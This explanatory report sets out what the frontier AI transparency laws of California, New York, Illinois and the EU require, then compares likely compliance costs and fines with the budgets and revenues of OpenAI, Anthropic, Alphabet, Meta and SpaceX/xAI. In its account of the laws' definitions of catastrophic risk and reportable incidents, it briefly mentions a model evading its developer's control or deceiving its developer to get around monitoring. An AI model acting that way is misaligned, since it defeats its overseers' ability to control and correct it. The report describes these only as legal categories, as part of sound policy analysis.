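# Compliance costs and fines under frontier AI transparency laws, compared with laboratory budgets

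## What do the frontier AI transparency laws require, and of whom?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Three American states have such laws. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The European Union's much broader AI Act places similar duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots and coding assistants.

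These laws cover companies mainly based on how much computation they use to train a model, and those companies keep buying more of it. Can the cost of obeying or breaking a disclosure law change how large a model a company decides to train? The answer depends largely on how fines and compliance costs compare with laboratory budgets, but also on what the laws require, because a company that can comply by publishing a document faces a different decision from one that needs a licence.

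### Which companies the laws cover

The three states use nearly the same definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving computation out of the first training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computation. Coverage therefore begins when training starts, possibly months before there is a product.

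Most duties fall on a narrower group, the large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company counts as a large developer. In all three states the main civil penalties apply only to this group. Smaller frontier developers must still provide a basic report on each model and report incidents, but they face no comparable fine for failing to do so.

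New York adopted these thresholds after revising its original bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and the final version became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Some summaries still describe the older text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) attributes to New York a test of $100 million in compute costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic harm. The amended statute, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no compute-cost test and sets the catastrophic-harm threshold at 50 people, as California does. Unlike California's law, it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic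 research at the state's accredited universities.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the text that the Senate passed 52–5 in May 2026. The House then passed the bill 110–0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendment, so this text should match the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever the developer's revenue. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a policy brief by an official of the EU's AI Office, estimates that about 33 models exceeded this threshold in July 2025, whereas those drafting the EU's guidance had expected to cover 5 to 15 providers. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one provider can have several models, but Prović still regards the threshold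 as a crude proxy that risks covering too many.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds; models with a link to New York | Same thresholds | All providers for basic duties, with some open-source exceptions; full duties above 10^25 FLOP |
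| Documents | Published: safety framework (large developers); transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Published: safety framework (large developers); transparency report | Published: safety framework (large developers); transparency report; redacted audit report with summary | Model documentation and copyright policy; public summary of training content; above 10^25 FLOP, a safety and security framework |
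| Reports to authorities | Office of Emergency Services: internal-use risk summaries every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Department of Financial Services: internal-use risk summaries every three months; critical incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | State emergency agency: internal-use risk summaries every three months; critical incidents within 72 hours (also to the Attorney General); disclosure statement every year | AI Office: model report at or shortly after release; serious incidents; information on request |
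| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for missing disclosure statements | Attorney General; emergency agency for missing disclosure statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission's power to fine from August 2, 2026 |
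| Text or summary | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | Prović |

### What developers must publish and report

The requirements in the state laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Ordinary harms such as defamation, bias or bad advice fall outside the definition.

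The main document the laws require is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it handles that risk. The statutes list ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the dangers of using its own models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough. A large developer must review its framework every year.

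The transparency report is a shorter document for each release. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

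A company does not have to produce a transparency report for a model it never releases, because the duty arises when it makes the model available to third parties. Quarterly summaries fill part of this gap. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, though in New York the regulator must agree to a different schedule. Of the reporting duties in the state laws, this one comes closest to covering large models still in development, but the state receives only a summary, after the company has done its own assessment.

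The laws define the critical safety incidents that developers must report narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even without injury, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

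Only Illinois also requires an audit. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to examine its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted materials, but the developer can require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The audit report covers whether the company substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and how good its internal controls are. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could, in principle, receive a clean report.

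The EU's substantive requirements are more demanding. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of models above the 10^25 threshold must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model weights and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties broadly, and the code of practice of July 2025 fills in the detail. Following the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but Prović expects those that do to face closer scrutiny. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the code's early signatories.

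### Disclosure and permission

None of the four laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it trains a model, even one ten times larger than its last. Drug approval, by contrast, keeps a medicine off the market until an agency has reviewed the maker's evidence and agreed to its sale. In the three states, an AI company can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model.

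New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a nearly identical rule from January 2027. These rules require registration rather than a license, since no provision lets the agency turn a developer away because of what it plans to train. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about the model. New York's regulator can write further rules, and under the statute it may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so the paperwork there could grow.

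The EU comes closer to controlling what companies do. Under the code, a provider compares its risk assessments with thresholds it set in advance, then decides whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop development. The company makes this decision itself, although in extreme cases the authorities can call for a model's removal from the market.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the claims. The law's own findings state that the major developers were already publishing risk frameworks voluntarily.

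The laws make those promises enforceable. SB 53 makes a large developer liable to a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and New York and Illinois copied the clause. Suppose a company's framework commits it to stop training any model that passes a certain test for biological-weapons knowledge until it has upgraded its security. If the company continues training without the upgrade, it breaks state law, even though no statute mentions that test or requires a pause. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

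The requirement that a company follow its own framework is the only way the state laws can reach a decision to scale up, and the company writes that framework. It can say little about training or promise little. After a material modification, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which no regulator has to accept. A company therefore risks a civil penalty if it quietly ignores its commitments, but not if it openly weakens them and explains why. Explaining a weaker safety policy in public can still harm the company in other ways.

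### Federal law

Congress could override the state laws, and there have been several attempts. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal policy group, the congressional effort began in June 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

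On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most developed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would freeze state AI laws for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Its requirements for frontier models closely track those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so developers would probably face one set of duties instead of three similar ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

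The state laws were still in place in the autumn. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published on October 22, counts all three as enacted, and on November 10 Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses. If Congress passes a law that preempts SB 53, California will not need to repeal it, because SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

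## How much do the leading laboratories spend and earn?

The size of a fine or compliance cost relative to a laboratory's budget depends on which budget figure is used. Public figures for one AI company can differ tenfold and all be correct because they cover different spending. For OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, outside estimates for 2024 put one final training run at about $400 million and the whole year's research and training compute at about $5 billion. A compliance cost of $4 million would be 1 percent of that run and less than a tenth of a percent of the year's compute.

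### Four yardsticks

The cost of a final training run covers the computing used to produce a released model. It excludes staff, abandoned attempts and earlier, smaller trial runs. It is a suitable comparison for the cost of duties that arise with each new model, such as the transparency report.

A year's spending on research and training compute includes the trial runs, so it is closer to what a company pays to stay at the frontier, although part of the money goes to projects that never become products.

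Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. One year's spending buys equipment that will work for several years, and much of that equipment answers users' queries or serves cloud customers instead of training models. Laboratories that rent their computing capacity have little capital expenditure of their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing and money behind AI models, notes that OpenAI did not own significant amounts of AI compute in 2024. OpenAI rented its chips from other companies, so adding those companies' capital expenditure to OpenAI's compute bill counts the same chips twice.

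The state laws use revenue in their $500 million test, and the EU bases its percentage fines on worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. News reports more often give the run rate, which is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025. The company's accounts for that year show $13.07 billion. Both figures can be correct because sales more than tripled in a year, but a fine calculated on the run rate would be about 50% larger than one calculated on the accounts.

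### What a training run costs

The main published method for estimating training costs comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024), which uses three approaches. One amortises the purchase price of the chips, counting only the part of their value that the training run used up. It multiplies the chip-hours in the run by the depreciated cost of a chip-hour, adds 23 percent for the networking that links the chips, and adds the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train.

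Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates instead gives estimates about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expect rental prices to overstate the true cost, since the big developers usually own their hardware or have private rental agreements.

The most detailed approach covers the full cost of developing a model, including experiments and research staff. For the models that Cottier and colleagues examined this way, with employees' stock pay included, staff made up 29–49 percent of the cost, computing hardware 47–64 percent and energy 2–6 percent. Without stock pay, the staff portion fell to 19–33 percent.

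The amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Cottier and colleagues calculated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that continued. The estimate is two and a half years old and is based mostly on models much smaller than today's.

Final training runs made up a small share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch based the total on press reports and estimated what the final runs of models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 would have cost at cloud prices. According to a summary by AIGazine, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. The final run of GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, cost about $400 million, or 8 percent of the research and development figure.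 About $4.5 billion went to basic research, experimental runs and models that OpenAI never released.

This estimate relies on press reports and covers one company in one year. Final runs were also a small share of research compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is a share of spending, whereas the laws count arithmetic operations. Experiments keep chips less busy than a long final run does, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending.

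A laboratory can nearly double its research spending without doing a larger final training run. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

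There appears to be no published estimate of training compute or cost for the leading closed models of 2026 (those with private weights), including OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Any figure for a current training run has to come from company-wide budgets, which are better documented.

### What the companies earn and spend

The best figures for OpenAI are from leaked accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on audited financial documents that, according to Zitron, the *Financial Times* independently verified. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) gives more detail. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. Of the 2025 research spending,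 $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier at the time. *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* (Republic World, 2026) puts total payments to Microsoft in 2025, for cloud services and research together, at roughly $17.2 billion.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, which fits the payments to Microsoft. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is less certain. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* bases its figure on a person familiar with what the company told investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months. A press report in September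 had put it near $70 billion. The lower figure fits the reported quarter much better, since $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year and sales were still rising.

Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report, again from unnamed sources, that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That forecast deserves some scepticism because quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

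Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in the autumn of 2026, so its figures come from a prospectus, which must include audited annual accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and its operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The company also plans to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the coming years, more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue.

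*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports this much larger figure from the same listing process, along with a net loss of $80.7 billion. The revenue is almost certainly for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up about 47 percent on the second quarter, which was up 144 percent on the first. These growth rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, or $16.3 billion together before rounding. Most of the $42 billion that Anthropic lost in 2025 came from accounting charges on liabilities tied to earlier fundraising, and the operating loss that year was a little over $8 billion. Similar charges probably explain the 2026 loss, because the operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

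Anthropic had about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, seven times its total for all of 2025. Under a law that uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, it still counts as a much smaller company than it now is. That will change in January 2027, when 2026 becomes the reference year.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is partly due to accounting. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. If fines were set as a percentage of revenue, two companies with identical sales to customers could therefore face different maximum fines.

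Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are much larger and fund AI mostly from their other businesses. In 2025, Alphabet's audited revenue was about $403 billion and Meta's was about $201 billion. According to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), Alphabet had revenue of $357.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans capital spending of $195–205 billion for the full year and expects a significant increase in 2027. Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026, including payments on finance leases.

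Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes what it spends on training models. Capital expenditure is a poor substitute because it also covers computers for search, advertising and Google's cloud business, but it does indicate how heavily both companies are investing. In the third quarter, it exceeded cash from operations by about $9.1 billion at Alphabet and about $2.1 billion at Meta.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, is no longer a separate business. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Since affiliates count, the relevant figure for the state laws is SpaceX's consolidated revenue for 2025, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives as $18.67 billion. The AI unit, which also includes the social network X, made up $3.2 billion of this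 and accounted for $12.7 billion of capital expenditure, according to the venture investor Tom Tunguz. Even on its own, it would be well above the $500 million threshold.

The unit now earns most of its revenue by renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). In the third quarter, it had $7.56 billion in revenue and $16.44 billion in capital expenditure (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). SpaceX's capital expenditure is therefore a poor guide to what xAI spends on Grok, and some of it will also be counted in Anthropic's compute costs.

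Reports conflict on how much SpaceX will spend next. Sriram wrote that the company expects capital spending to stay near the third quarter's $19.6 billion, but Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief expects $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter. If the higher forecast is right, the group will have spent at least $65 billion in 2026, not counting the second quarter.

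All amounts in the table are in billions of US dollars. "Company" marks figures that a company has published but auditors have not yet checked.

| Company | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Research or compute spending | Capital expenditure | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.07 (audited, leaked) | about 10 (unnamed source) | Research and development, 2025: 19.18 (audited, leaked). Compute, 2026: about 50 (commitment, per Epoch) | Rents most of its capacity | Jacobs; The Information; Epoch AI |
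| Anthropic | nearly 4.6 (prospectus) | 16.96 (company) | Compute and infrastructure, 2025: 7.33 (prospectus) | Future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations: 518 (prospectus) | Reuters; *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* |
| Alphabet | about 403 (audited) | 127.6 (company) | Not published separately | 2026 plan: 195–205 (company) | Annual accounts; ABC Color; TheWrap |
| Meta | about 201 (audited) | 64.6 (company) | Not published separately | 2026 plan: 135–145 (company) | Annual accounts; Meta |
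| SpaceX, parent of xAI | 18.67, of which AI unit 3.2 (audited) | 14.58, of which AI unit 7.56 (company) | Not published separately | AI unit, 2025: 12.7 (audited); July–September 2026: 16.44 (company) | Axios; Tom Tunguz; EconoTimes |

### A low and a high budget for one run

The low figure is the price of the smallest run that the state laws cover, one of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training, though in practice a run might achieve 40 percent of that. It would then take 32,000 chips about three months, or 2,190 hours, to reach 10^26 operations. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs 32,000 × 2,190 × $2, or about $140 million. At $4 an hour it would cost $280 million. A company that owns its chips might pay about half the rental price, if the gap that Cottier and colleagues found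 still holds.

The high figure starts from the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. Epoch estimates that research and training took about 71 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. In 2025, research made up about 62 percent of its payments to Microsoft, though those payments may include more than compute. If research and training take two-thirds of the 2026 commitment, they will cost about $33 billion. If the largest final run again takes 8 percent of that, it will cost about $2.7 billion, which rounds to $3 billion.

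The 8 percent is the weakest input because it comes from a single model. A laboratory that put a larger share of its annual spending into one very large run could easily exceed it, and at 20 percent the run would cost $6.7 billion. The cost could also be lower, because OpenAI may not spend everything it has committed and a flagship model's final run can be smaller than its predecessor's, as GPT-5's was. The $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues projected for 2027 and GPT-4.5's estimated $400 million both lie between the two figures.

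Both figures leave out staff and the experiments that come before a final run. A company that decides to scale up also commits to these expenses. OpenAI's research and training compute for 2026 would be about eleven times the high figure.

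## What does it cost to comply?

Complying with the transparency laws probably costs a large developer between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which is small compared with training runs that cost $140 million to $3 billion. No developer appears to have published its actual spending, so this range is based on estimates of how much work the laws create and what the people doing it earn.

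Only work that a company would not otherwise have done counts as a compliance cost. If a company would have tested its model for biological-weapons knowledge anyway, its compliance costs include the summary and the legal review, not the test. But if competition would later have led the company to cut its testing, and the law prevents that, the full price of the tests becomes a compliance cost. An estimate that assumes today's voluntary safety work would continue without the law could therefore be too low in a few years.

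### The work behind each duty

The frontier AI framework takes the most planning. Safety researchers have to define the capability thresholds, security staff have to explain how they protect the model weights, and lawyers have to check each promise because the company becomes liable for keeping it. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson warns developers not to leave the framework to the last week, because they need test results they can explain before they can write a convincing one. Most of the effort should fall in the first year, with a lighter annual review afterwards.

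Each release requires a new transparency report. The staff who ran the tests summarise them, and lawyers look for misleading statements and decide what to redact. Since a system card can serve as the report, a company that already publishes one mostly has to check it against the law's list of required contents. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk should be short, because they condense assessments that the company has already made. A company that releases six models or major updates a year would publish or file just over 20 documents in that time: a reviewed framework, six transparency reports, twelve quarterly summaries (the same four texts, sent to three states), one or two disclosure statements and, from 2028, an audit report. That is enough to keep a few people busy, but most of the documents would draw on existing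 material.

The cost of incident reporting is harder to estimate. The laws define reportable incidents so narrowly that a company might go years without one, but it still needs a way to get bad news to senior managers quickly. In the same article, Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, doubts that companies can easily meet New York's 72-hour deadline while still working out what went wrong.

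Illinois adds a standing process for whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who manage safety risks report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. Many large companies already run an ethics hotline, so complying may mean extending one.

Each additional state has added little to the cost of compliance so far. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Atleson expects a developer that complies in California to be "most of the way there" in New York. Agarwal usually sets up a baseline program that covers about 90 percent of a client's obligations under the relevant laws, then adds the remaining 10 percent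 state by state. The laws differ mainly in their agencies, audit requirements and whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal standard could remove some of the duplication, but Illinois will accept one as a substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

In the RAISE Act, New York's legislature acknowledged, as California's had, that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but added that not every developer was providing consistent and sufficient information. For the leading companies, then, much of the work predates the laws, and the extra cost comes from filling gaps, meeting deadlines and having lawyers review documents that can now expose them to penalties.

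### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed published estimate of compliance costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a memo that The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wrote in December 2023 while EU negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act. It covers Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation. The article would have required developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system.

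The memo first estimates the cost of internal evaluation. It assumes that each model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs five extra full-time staff for three months, on top of the company's existing testing team. Three are operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are research scientists on €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement for this kind of work. Three months' pay for all five comes to about €362,500. The memo lengthens the work by a third for every tenfold increase in training compute, so evaluating a 10^26 FLOP model takes 5.33 months and costs €644,042.

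The Future Society's estimate for external evaluation includes an outside expert, who costs $3,000 a day and works ten days for each month of the evaluation. The developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half staff to help, and the evaluating firm charges a flat €30,000 for its other expenses. For a 10^24 model, the evaluation lasts one month and costs about €92,000. The Future Society assumes that one model in ten fails at this size and needs a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost to €101,162. At 10^26, the evaluation takes three months and nine models in ten need a repeat, so the expected cost is €410,201.

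Documentation and quality management add a flat €360,000. The figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 estimate for high-risk AI systems, a different category in the Act that includes products such as hiring software.

| | Model of 10^24 FLOP | Model of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
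| Total compliance cost | about €824,000 | about €1.41 million |
| Investment needed to build the model | €60.7 million | €1.99 billion |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The share falls because compliance costs less than double between the two columns while the investment grows more than thirtyfold.

### Problems with the estimate

Anyone can reproduce the memo's totals from its inputs, but the inputs are less reliable. The Future Society called its calculations back-of-the-envelope, and it had no technical standards for Article 28b to work from. The column for a 10^26 model was a projection, because no private developer had yet trained one.

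A low figure also helped the memo's case, since it used the estimate to recommend stricter binding rules than those under negotiation. To its credit, the memo assumed San Francisco salaries and high failure rates, both of which raise the estimate.

The memo's choice of denominator lowers the share, and it matters much more than the salaries. The €1.99 billion includes the full purchase price of the chips and networking equipment for a 10^26 run, although hardware lasts for several models and OpenAI rents most of its capacity. The Future Society defended including the full price on the grounds that capital is the real bottleneck and that leading developers often buy their own chips. At the rental prices used earlier for the low budget, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million. With that denominator, the memo's €1.41 million, or roughly $1.5 million at its own exchange rate, would be 1.1 percent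 of the cost of the run instead of 0.07 percent.

The result for GPT-4 is similar. The memo puts the investment at €457 million and compliance at 0.22 percent of it. Measured against Cottier and colleagues' estimate of about $40 million for the training run, compliance is nearly 3 percent. The headline figure of 0.07 percent therefore understates the share for a single run by a factor of ten or more. At 1 to 3 percent of one run, the share is still small, but a project manager would notice it.

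The law has also changed. The final Act and the code of practice call for incident reports, model reports and security for the weights, and the American states call for published frameworks. The memo does not estimate the cost of any of these separately. Security could be the largest omission, since protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service costs far more than writing documents. How much of that is a compliance cost is debatable, because a company that has spent billions on its models has its own strong reasons to prevent theft.

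### The sum with 2026 prices

Salaries for AI researchers have risen since 2023, and a large developer now has several releases a year to document. Doubling every price in the memo raises the compliance cost for a 10^26 model from $1.5 million to $3.1 million. If a developer releases six such models a year and none of the work carries over between them, the annual bill is about $18 million.

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, or about $53 million a day. At that rate, $18 million in compliance costs would equal roughly eight hours of research and development spending.

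The doubling of pay is an assumption, and if pay has tripled, the figure is $27 million. Assuming that nothing carries over is almost certainly too pessimistic, because a company writes its quality management system once and then maintains it. But the sum covers only the tasks in the 2023 memo, and leaves out the annual audit and the fees that two states will charge.

### Audits and regulators' fees

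New York and Illinois make large frontier developers pay the costs of administering each state's law. New York's Department of Financial Services will divide these costs, direct and indirect, among the developers in what the statute calls pro rata shares. Illinois does the same and can add any deficit from earlier years. Neither statute sets an amount or a ceiling, or specifies how to calculate each company's share.

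The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the week the legislature passed the bill, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight positions and outside consultants. The estimate includes the cost of reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services, so it may not match the department's final duties.

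If New York's office also cost $2 million a year and OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX shared it equally, each would pay $400,000 a year, or less if other companies also contributed. New York's regulator may well spend more than that. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the department is one of the country's most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators. If the office cost ten times as much, each company would pay $4 million a year, and an equal charge in Illinois would bring the total to $8 million.

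The Illinois audit has no market price yet, because no state has required one before. It is narrower in scope than a safety evaluation, because the auditor reviews compliance and internal controls and does not have to retest the model. That suggests a few people would spend several weeks reading documents and interviewing staff. Five auditors working 60 days each at the memo's rate of $3,000 a day would cost $900,000. Ten auditors working for half a year, or about 130 days each, at $6,000 a day would cost $7.8 million.

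The auditors must also have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, which could make them more expensive than ordinary compliance auditors. Outside checks are cheap in other regulated industries. The Future Society found prices of about €8,500 to approve a type of car and €50,000 for the riskiest medical devices. A frontier developer will probably pay much more, at least until several firms offer the service.

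The high figures for the audit and both states' fees add about $16 million a year to the $18 million for evaluation and documentation, for a total of $34 million.

### How wrong could the estimate be?

The table compares that total with two much larger ones. It assumes an extra employee costs $1 million a year, including stock and overheads, which is a little over twice the top salary in the 2023 memo. The 100-person case represents a company that builds a whole department for these laws. The 500-person case represents a company that has to build its safety assessment almost from scratch. The budgets are OpenAI's research and development spending and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, both for 2025.

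| Case | Annual cost | Share of OpenAI's $19.18 billion | Share of Anthropic's $7.33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's figure, one model | $1.5 million | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Six models, prices doubled, plus audit and fees | $34 million | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 extra staff, plus audit and fees | $116 million | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 500 extra staff, plus audit and fees | $516 million | 2.7% | 7.0% |

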